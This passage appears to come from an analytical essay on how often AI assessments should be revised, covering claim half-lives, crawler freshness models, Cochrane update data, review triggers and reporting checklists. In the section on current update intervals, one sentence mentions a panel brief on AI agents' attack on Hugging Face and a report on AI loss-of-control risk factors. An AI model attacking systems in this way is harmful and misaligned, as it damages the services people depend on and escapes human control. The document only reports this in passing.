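Simple arithmetic converts a half-life into an update interval. Nobody has measured a general half-life for claims about AI, so it makes sense to try several values, such as 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and see how much the interval changes. The simplest calculation assumes that claims go out of date at a constant rate.

### Keeping a minimum share of claims good

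Let h be the half-life of the claims, I the interval between editions and d the publication lag, all in months. The evidence in an edition is d months old when the edition comes out and I + d months old when the next edition replaces it. To keep a share q of the claims good until then,

I + d ≤ h × log₂(1/q)

With a half-life of 12 months and a target of 80%, the right-hand side is 12 × log₂(1.25), or about 3.9 months. Subtracting a lag of two months, roughly that of the second *International AI Safety Report*, leaves 1.9 months, so the assessor would have to publish a new edition about every eight weeks.

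The table gives the longest interval, in months, that meets various targets with a two-month lag.

| Half-life | 90% still good | 80% | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | 1.0 |
| 6 months | Impossible | Impossible | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 12 months | Impossible | 1.9 | 4.2 | 10.0 |
| 24 months | 1.6 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 22.0 |

"Impossible" means that too many claims go out of date before publication. With a half-life of six months, only 79% of claims are still current after a two-month lag, so an edition would miss an 80% target on the day it came out. More frequent editions wouldn't help. The assessor would have to shorten the lag, accept a lower target or leave out the claims that change fastest.

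### The average share while an edition is current

The target above applies to an edition's last day, when it is at its worst. Most people will read it earlier. The average share still good while an edition is current is

2^(−d/h) × (1 − 2^(−I/h)) ÷ (ln 2 × I/h)

In a yearly report whose claims have a half-life of 12 months, a two-month lag before publication leaves about 89% of the claims current when the report comes out. That share falls to about 45% by the time the next edition appears. The average over the year is 0.89 × 0.72, or about 64%, where 0.72 accounts for the losses after publication.

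| Half-life | Average with an edition every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 34% | 45% |
| 6 months | 43% | 57% | 67% |
| 12 months | 64% | 75% | 82% |
| 24 months | 80% | 87% | 90% |

Each extra edition helps less than the one before. With a half-life of 12 months, going from one edition a year to two adds 11 percentage points to the average share of claims that are still good, and going from two to four adds fewer than seven. That average can't exceed the share still good at publication, however many editions there are. If the half-life is three months, the share at publication is only 63%.

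Cho and Garcia-Molina derived the same formula, without the lag, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, which studies how often a search engine should revisit web pages to keep its stored copies up to date. Keeping an average of 80% of the copies up to date requires visiting each page about twice as often as it changes. For claims with a half-life of 12 months, that means an update every eight months, or every 3.8 months if there is a two-month publication lag. Publishing faster can therefore help readers as much as publishing more often.

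Regular timing also matters. Without a lag, an average of 72% of the claims in a yearly report with a 12-month half-life would still be current. If editions came at random times but still averaged one a year, the figure would drop to 59%, because long gaps between editions would take up more of the time.

The average gives every day equal weight, but people don't consult a report equally often throughout the year. The second *International AI Safety Report* came out in the same month as the AI Impact Summit in India, which it was meant to inform. For a minister who read it only for the summit, only the lag mattered, not the update interval.

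### Adding the cost of an update

So far, the formulas treat updates as free. Let c be the cost of an update and L the monthly cost of relying on an assessment in which every claim is stale. The rate at which claims fail is λ = ln 2 ÷ h. If we ignore the lag, the stale share starts at zero after each update and grows by about λ a month, so on average it is about λI ÷ 2. The total cost per month is therefore roughly

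c/I + L × λI/2

Longer intervals reduce the cost of updating but increase the cost of stale claims. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

I = √(2c ÷ (λL))

If an update costs as much as one month of relying on a completely stale assessment (c/L = 1 month), the best interval is about 5.9 months for a half-life of 12 months and 4.2 months for a half-life of 6 months. Halving the half-life shortens the interval by only 29%, because each extra update adds to the total cost.

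The square-root formula is approximate because it assumes that the stale share of claims grows at a constant rate. Growth actually slows as fewer claims are left to go stale. A calculation that accounts for this slowdown gives somewhat longer intervals.

| Half-life | Best interval by the square-root formula | Best interval without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.9 months | 3.9 months |
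| 6 months | 4.2 months | 5.0 months |
| 12 months | 5.9 months | 6.7 months |
| 24 months | 8.3 months | 9.1 months |

The square-root formula can be badly wrong for very short half-lives. A claim with a half-life of two months lasts 2.9 months on average (h ÷ ln 2), so an update can't save more than 2.9 months' worth of L. An update that costs three months' worth of L therefore always costs more than it saves, but the formula still gives an update interval of 4.2 months.

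In practice, c is easier to estimate than L. A team can add up its working hours, but few people could estimate the loss from relying on stale claims for a month. Because the interval depends on the square root of c/L, an estimate of c/L that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two.

The formula can also be run backwards to show what a proposed interval implies. One example is the proposal to repeat studies like the $1.9 million laboratory trial of novices every six months. If each repeat cost the same and the half-life were 12 months, that interval would be best if a stale answer cost about $1.8 million a month:

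L = 2c ÷ (λI²) = 2 × 1.9 ÷ (0.058 × 36) ≈ 1.8

A government worried about biological weapons might find that reasonable, but a university department probably wouldn't. Repeats that reuse the original design should cost less.

### Claims that change too fast to chase

Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that when only a limited number of checks is possible, checking the fastest-changing claims most often can be the worst choice.

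They give the example of two web pages, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day, and a search engine that can make only one visit. If it visits the slow page at midday, there is a 1/2 chance that the page has already changed, in which case the new copy will stay correct for the remaining half-day. The expected gain is 1/2 × 1/2, or a quarter of a day. For the fast page, the chance is the same but the new copy stays correct for only 1/18 of a day, so the expected gain is 1/2 × 1/18, or 1/36 of a day, which is one ninth as much.

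In a larger example, five pages change between one and five times a day, and the search engine can make five visits a day in total. The bottom row gives the result of their formula for each way of dividing the visits.

| Changes per day | Visits in proportion to changes | Equal visits | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.14 |
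| 5 | 1.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Average share of copies up to date | 31.7% | 36.5% | 37.4% |

The best plan never visits the page that changes fastest. Visiting every page equally often does almost as well, and Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that when pages change at different rates, this always does better than visiting each page in proportion to how often it changes. Assessors rarely know the half-lives of their claims, but they may lose little by checking all of them equally often.

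For example, an AI assessment might contain 300 claims. A hundred are about which model leads a ranking and have a half-life of seven weeks, the median time a model kept the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Another hundred are about capabilities and have a half-life of six months. The last hundred are findings about users and have a half-life of 24 months. The team has time for 200 checks a year.

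- If it checks claims in proportion to how fast they change, about 84 of the 300 will be good at any time.
- If it checks them all equally often, about 133 will be good.
- The best plan keeps about 140 good. It spends roughly 124 checks a year on capabilities, 76 on users and none on rankings.

Rankings suit a live tracker much better than a report. With a half-life of seven weeks and a publication lag of two months, the model that a report names as the leader has only a 42% chance of still leading when the report comes out. Over the year after publication, the report would be right about 8% of the time. A web page updated weekly would be right about 95% of the time, and each update would take very little work if software collected the scores. A report can then link to the tracker and explain what the scores mean.

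This result depends on counting a copy as either up to date or not, however old it is. Cho and Garcia-Molina also looked for the plan that minimised how long copies had been out of date. In that plan, the page that changed fastest received the most visits, though only slightly more than the slowest (1.09 a day compared with 0.84). This measure better suits a claim whose error keeps growing. A time horizon from two years ago is far more misleading than one from last spring, so an assessor shouldn't abandon the figure just because it changes quickly.

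The other condition is that all pages matter equally. *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling* (Azar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2018) gives each page its own weight, such as how often people request it, and finds that the best plan drops a page only when its importance divided by its rate of change falls below a threshold that depends on the budget. A claim that is ten times as important can therefore change ten times as fast and still deserve checking. Whether open models can help criminals attack hospitals belongs in the assessment even though the answer may change quickly, while the tracker can cover which model leads by half a point.

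The basic model also assumes that nobody tells the search engine when a page has changed. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) extends the model to include unreliable signals that a page has changed. Announcements of new AI models give assessors similar signals, so they can start a review before the scheduled date.

### The case against frequent updates

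Medical researchers have found that many updates change very little. Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, used to have a policy of assessing each review every two years and updating it if necessary. In *Investing in updating*, French, McDonald and colleagues compared 362 reviews in the 1998 and 2002 versions of Cochrane's database. Reviewers had updated 254 of them, but only 23 (9%) had a different conclusion. In 117 cases, the reviewers had searched again without adding any new studies.

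*The epidemiology of systematic review updates*, by Bastian, Doust and colleagues, found an even lower rate. Among 177 Cochrane reviews updated in 2003, the update led to a major change in the conclusions of about five (2.8%). Readers learn something when a new search confirms an old conclusion, but the work of confirming it could have gone into another review. French and colleagues suggested setting priorities for individual reviews instead of using the same interval for all.

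These rates don't transfer directly to AI. If 9% of conclusions change in four years, a constant rate implies a half-life of about 29 years. If claims about AI had a half-life of 12 months, 9% would be out of date in seven weeks, and about 16% by the time of a quarterly update. The comparison is rough, because a review's overall conclusion is harder to overturn than a single claim. Still, the Cochrane figures are a better argument against monthly updates to an AI assessment than against quarterly ones.

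Updating more often also creates more opportunities for error. French and colleagues warn that repeated significance tests can produce positive results by chance. If a treatment does nothing and reviewers test the pooled data at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. AI assessors run a similar risk when they compare models after every release, which is another reason to require a change larger than the margin of error.

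An early update may also rely on one-sided evidence. French and colleagues point out that trials with positive results often appear sooner than those with negative or null results. In AI, developers usually publish favourable scores when they release a model, while independent testers need time to find its weaknesses. An update written a week after a release may therefore contain little more than the developer's own figures.

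Reviewers also have limited time. More than 100 experts contribute to the *International AI Safety Report*. If each spent two days on an edition, a yearly report would take 200 working days and a monthly one 2,400, the equivalent of about eleven people working full time. Many would probably decline monthly reviews or read less carefully, so monthly editions could also be less reliable. Updating a single chapter takes fewer people, so short intervals are more realistic for a few subjects than for a whole report.

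### Update intervals now in use

In the International AI Safety Report's October 2025 announcement, Bengio described the first Key Update as a bridge to the next full edition. The PR Newswire release for the second Key Update included no dates for further updates.

The second full edition came out 14 months after the first edition's evidence cutoff. With a half-life of 12 months, about 45% of the first edition's claims would still have held by then. The audit of ten of its claims found that six still held, which is closer to what a 19-month half-life would predict.

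The first Key Update probably did a good deal to keep claims current on the subjects it covered. If claims about capabilities have a half-life of six months and the update had a two-month lag, it would have raised the average share of those claims that were still current during the year between editions from 44% to 56%. An update's exact date matters much less than whether it appears at all. This one came eight and a half months after the first edition, and moving it to the midpoint of the year would have raised the average only to 58%.

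This is why it matters that no Key Update had appeared by October 2026, when the second edition's evidence was ten months old. About 56% of the edition's claims would still have been up to date with a half-life of 12 months, but only 31% with a half-life of six.

The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the UN's scientific panel on AI to produce one summary report a year and lets it add thematic briefs as it sees fit. The panel also updates the General Assembly on its work up to twice a year, but those updates are for hearing governments' views, so they don't necessarily bring any claims up to date.

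The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* web page. That is about ten months after the preliminary report came out. With a half-life of 12 months and a two-month lag, the share of claims still good would average 68% over those ten months and fall to 50% by the end.

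The preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, a task length that was correct in July 2026 would be too low by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 by May 2027. The panel wrote that any snapshot of the field "requires a commitment to revision" and promised to update the report progressively during the year.

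The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* also describes the panel as an "early-warning system". A yearly report is too slow for that, so the thematic briefs will have to provide most of the warnings. The first brief, on AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, appeared on 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version". Publishing before the final edit is a sensible way to shorten the lag, provided the panel corrects any mistakes later.

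Both bodies time their main reports for international meetings, so governments get recent evidence when they are most likely to use it. But the timing is not based on how fast the claims go out of date.

Rules for companies need longer update intervals than reports, because companies need time to comply. One example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. If officials revised such a code every two years, a claim about capabilities with a half-life of 12 months would have only a 25% chance of still holding by the next revision, even with no publication lag. A duty to test models before release would last much longer, because it doesn't depend on what any particular model can do. It would be better to put the duties in the code and keep model names and benchmark scores in a separate document that officials can revise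 more often.

### When one release outdates many claims

All these intervals assume a constant rate of decay. Cho and Garcia-Molina had good evidence for this assumption for web pages. They collected about 720,000 pages from 270 sites every day from February to June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the pattern expected from a constant rate. Nobody has done a similar check for claims about AI.

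The audit of the first *International AI Safety Report* suggests that claims don't go out of date at a constant rate. At a constant rate with a half-life of 19 months, 96% of the claims would still be good after one month and 65% after a year. The actual share was 80% both times, because OpenAI's o3 had outdated two of the ten claims at the start and the other eight were still good a year later. Ten claims are too few to establish the true pattern, however.

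An extreme case shows how much this matters. Suppose claims go stale only when a major model comes out. Each release makes a fifth of the remaining claims stale, and releases come at random, about three and a half months apart on average. The average loss is then the same as with a constant half-life of 12 months, so 80% of the claims should still be good after 3.9 months. But the actual result depends on how many releases there have been:

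| Major releases in 3.9 months | Probability | Share of claims still good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 100% |
| One | 37% | 80% |
| Two or more | 31% | 64% or less |

An assessor who chose 3.9 months to keep 80% of the claims good would miss that target nearly a third of the time. In another third of cases, the assessor would find nothing to change at the update. To be 90% sure of meeting the target, the assessor would have to keep I + d below 1.8 months, which is impossible with a two-month lag.

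Shortening the fixed interval is an inefficient way to deal with these jumps, because most of the extra updates would fall in quiet periods. It would be more efficient to keep a longer interval and reserve some of the year's budget for the weeks after a major release. If the team considers the work of one update as bad as relying on a completely stale assessment for a month, and the half-life is 12 months, it might plan an edition every six or seven months and keep a few reviewers available in between.

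## Triggers, expiry dates and dated wording

Besides updating at fixed intervals, assessors can use triggers, which are events that start a review before the next update is due. The release of a much better model could be one such trigger.

### How often a trigger would fire

One simple trigger is a new leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Going by The Decoder's count, it would fire about seven times a year. Another trigger would fire once the best score has risen by a set number of points since the evidence cutoff. Epoch AI puts the recent rise at about 15 points a year, which gives the firing rates below. The last column assumes claims have a half-life of 12 months.

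| Trigger | Reviews a year | Typical wait | Claims stale by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| New leader on the ECI | About 7 | 7 weeks | 9% |
| Rise of 5 points | 3 | 4 months | 21% |
| Rise of 12 points | Just over 1 | Almost 10 months | 43% |

A new leader is often only slightly better than the old one. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160. A month earlier, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) had given GPT-5.5 Pro a 90% interval of about 155 to 161, so the lead was well within the margin of error. A 12-point trigger avoids such false alarms, but by the time it fires, more than 40% of the claims may be out of date. Five points is a reasonable compromise for claims about general capability. It is a little more than half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about eight points.

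The actual waits would vary a lot. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a five-point trigger would not have fired for about 18 months. It would then have fired twice in about three months, for o1-mini and o1. According to Epoch AI, the record rose from Claude Fable 5's 161 to 174 when Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026. That rise of 13 points in five months was about twice the usual rate. Unlike a fixed interval, a trigger based on points brings reviews forward when progress speeds up.

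Some of those 13 points may come from changes to the index. Epoch AI added seven benchmarks to it in July, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a new way of calculating the scores and their uncertainty. Small revisions can decide whether a trigger fires. Claude Fable 5 scored 161, which is 11 points above GPT-5 and too small a gap to fire a 12-point trigger, but in another set of Epoch AI's scores the gap was at least 12. Assessors should therefore record both the leading model at the evidence cutoff and its score, and later compare that model with the new leader in the same edition of the index.

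### Triggers for single claims

A general index can miss changes in a particular skill, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's large gain at using a computer, so important claims need their own triggers.

| What the claim depends on | Trigger |
|---|---|
| A named threshold | The first model to cross it |
| A particular model | The developer retires the model or changes how the product uses it |
| A benchmark | Someone withdraws or corrects it, or finds serious errors in it |
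| Developers' control over access | An open model matches the closed one |

Developers sometimes announce the earliest date on which they might retire a model. Anthropic will not retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Researchers who rely on results from that model have at least until then to test it alongside a successor.

When a trigger depends on a benchmark's status, assessors need to decide whose judgement of the benchmark to use. For example, a trigger tied to Epoch AI's rating of SWE-bench Verified would have fired more than six months after OpenAI abandoned the test. In October, Epoch AI announced an initiative to audit benchmarks, which could make problems with them easier to track.

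### False alarms and missed changes

Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released eight models, by TecAdmin's count. A team that started a review after each release would have had eight under way at once. Waiting about two weeks after the first release and reviewing them all together would be better, and would also give independent testers time to publish results.

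A more capable model may not change the practical conclusion. In early December, the commentator thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, but he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5 because he found the new model less useful in many ways. This is one person's experience, but it shows why a release should prompt a check of the claim instead of an automatic rewrite.

Missing a change is more serious, and results can change without a new model. Changing two settings, for example, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite work by METR in which the test setup mattered much more on some tasks than the model version did. Assessors should therefore treat a major new tool or harness as a trigger too. They may also be able to anticipate some changes, as the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that experiments to get the most out of current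 models could be a cheap way to predict what later models will do.

A trigger also depends on somebody publishing the new evidence. If nobody repeats a trial, no result will ever start a review, so every claim needs a latest review date as well. This backup costs little. Suppose five-point rises come at random, once every four months on average, and the team also reviews its claims whenever six months pass without one. The number of reviews a year rises from three to just under four:

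12 ÷ [4 × (1 − e^(−6/4))] ≈ 3.9

### Searching for new evidence

Medical researchers have tested how to look for such evidence efficiently. Shojania and colleagues, who measured how quickly medical reviews go out of date, compared five search protocols. The best combination had two parts:

- a PubMed feature that finds related articles, which they applied to the three newest and three largest trials in each review
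- a search for the same patients and treatment, with a filter for studies of therapy

Together, these found most of the new evidence that signalled a need to update. The median review had 71 new records to screen, which would take just over an hour at a minute each.

Shojania and colleagues thought surveillance was more promising than predicting from a review's features whether it would soon need updating, but they also wanted more research on surveillance. They argued that updating every review every two years would miss many earlier changes, while a shorter interval would use a lot of resources. About two-thirds of the 19 organisations that answered their survey had no formal policy on updating reviews, although almost half searched the literature periodically.

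Surveillance would be harder for AI, because much of the evidence appears in company announcements and on leaderboards that no index like PubMed covers. It could also take far longer, since screening 71 records for each of 300 claims would take about 355 hours. Assessors should therefore search once for each subject and check all the related claims together.

### Expiry dates

*AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) proposes giving every piece of evidence behind a software team's decisions a "valid until" date. When the date passes, the team must recheck the evidence, record a reason for continuing to rely on it, or retire the decision.

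Gilda and Gilda tried this on 62 past decisions from two of their own projects. Within two months, 14 of the decisions rested on expired evidence. The teams had discovered 12 of these only during incidents or redesign work, and the other two went unnoticed until the audit. But Gilda and Gilda set the expiry dates themselves, and earlier dates would have meant more expired evidence. They also didn't know when the decisions had actually become wrong.

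The system lowers the reliability of expired evidence to 0.1 out of 1, however strong it was before. This is too harsh for an AI assessment, since a good trial doesn't become nearly worthless on its expiry date. It would be more accurate to mark the claim "not checked since [date of last review]" and leave the strength of the evidence unchanged.

### Iacono's six practices

Iacono combines triggers and dates in six practices for researchers who publish studies of AI models:

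1. Classify the main claim by type, so that readers know how easily a new model could overturn it.
2. Publish "Model Facts", including the exact version, test dates, settings, tools and number of repeats.
3. When a journal accepts the study, add a note on relevant new models and explain which conclusions they might affect.
4. For claims that are both important and likely to change, choose a small set of cases in advance to rerun on a newer model.
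5. Keep the original analysis and publish the rerun as a dated addition, whatever it shows.
6. Set a trigger or date for the next review, and report each result with its model, date and settings.

Iacono calls the small rerun in the fourth practice a "sentinel bridge". It should focus on the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as borderline questions, known types of failure and examples where a mistake would be dangerous. He gives no standard size because the right number of cases depends on the task and the stakes.

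The Oxford experiment on medical advice would suit this approach. Researchers could give a current chatbot the 16 opening messages in which users left out information the model needed, and count how often it asks for what is missing. If it asked in only two cases, the original explanation would probably still apply, whereas 14 would be a good reason to repeat the full experiment. Only that experiment could show whether patients make better choices.

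Testing a new model only on questions an old model got wrong can make the new model look better than it is. Suppose the old model has an even chance of answering each of 40 questions correctly and gets 20 wrong. If it tried those 20 again, it would get about ten right without having improved. Researchers should therefore also rerun the old model on those questions, if it is still available.

Iacono followed his own advice and plans to review his paper by 17 July 2027, or sooner if he adds more studies or new evidence changes his framework. He hasn't tested whether the practices he recommends lead to better decisions, and he leaves open whether a small rerun predicts the result of a full one.

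### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a more detailed reporting standard called VERSIO-AI. Version 1.2 has 13 items in four groups:

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; provider and access method; test dates |
| Comparison | Reason for choosing that model from its family; whether the claim is about the frontier, models in ordinary use or one class of model; what the researchers compared it with |
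| Settings | Reasoning on or off; reasoning effort; tools; software around the model; prompts |
| Conclusions | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusions match the evidence |

They suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the kind of model the claim is about, or, where that applies, whether reasoning was on. Most papers would need only about two extra sentences, but this would still be a big change, since only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models in their audit disclosed whether reasoning was on.

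The separate specification for VERSIO-AI has a different rejection rule, based on the model version and test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor haven't yet reconciled the two rules. Journals should require the test date along with the other three items, because readers can't judge how old a claim is without it. VERSIO-AI also has no item for a trigger or review date, which Iacono's practices would add.

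Nobody has shown that VERSIO-AI improves decisions either. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, but they acknowledge that linking any improvement to the checklist would take a separate study.

### Three claims rewritten

The table applies these ideas to an inability claim, a ranking and a risk rating. The ranking uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The update signals and review dates are illustrative.

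| Original | Rewritten | Update signal | Review by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can't do a week's work alone. | In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, working alone with software tools, could complete half of the tasks that take skilled people 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 66 hours). It would probably fail at most week-long tasks. | A time horizon of at least 40 hours | September 2026 |
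| Claude Fable 5.2 is the best AI model. | In mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, which always uses reasoning, had the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at 65. | Another model leads by at least two points | 15 December 2026 |
| OpenAI's models pose a high cyber risk. | In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. This was a precaution, as OpenAI had not established that the model had reached that level. | OpenAI rates a model "Critical" or withdraws the "High" rating | August 2026 |

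The first review date is roughly when the time horizon would reach 40 hours if it kept doubling every four months. A scheduled August review of the risk rating would have come just before OpenAI's first "Critical" rating on 1 September, so the trigger would have caught a change that the review missed.

The rewritten claims are easier to check but harder to use. The first has grown from seven words to more than 40, and a minister with a two-page briefing may not read it. A shorter version could keep the date and the type of task: "In early 2026, the best AI agents usually failed at software tasks that take people a week." The settings, update signal and review date can go in a table at the back for the people who maintain the assessment.

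Even with the short version, the minister still has to work out whether it is true today. The assessor can judge that better, and should add a sentence such as "This has probably changed, because the length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every four months."
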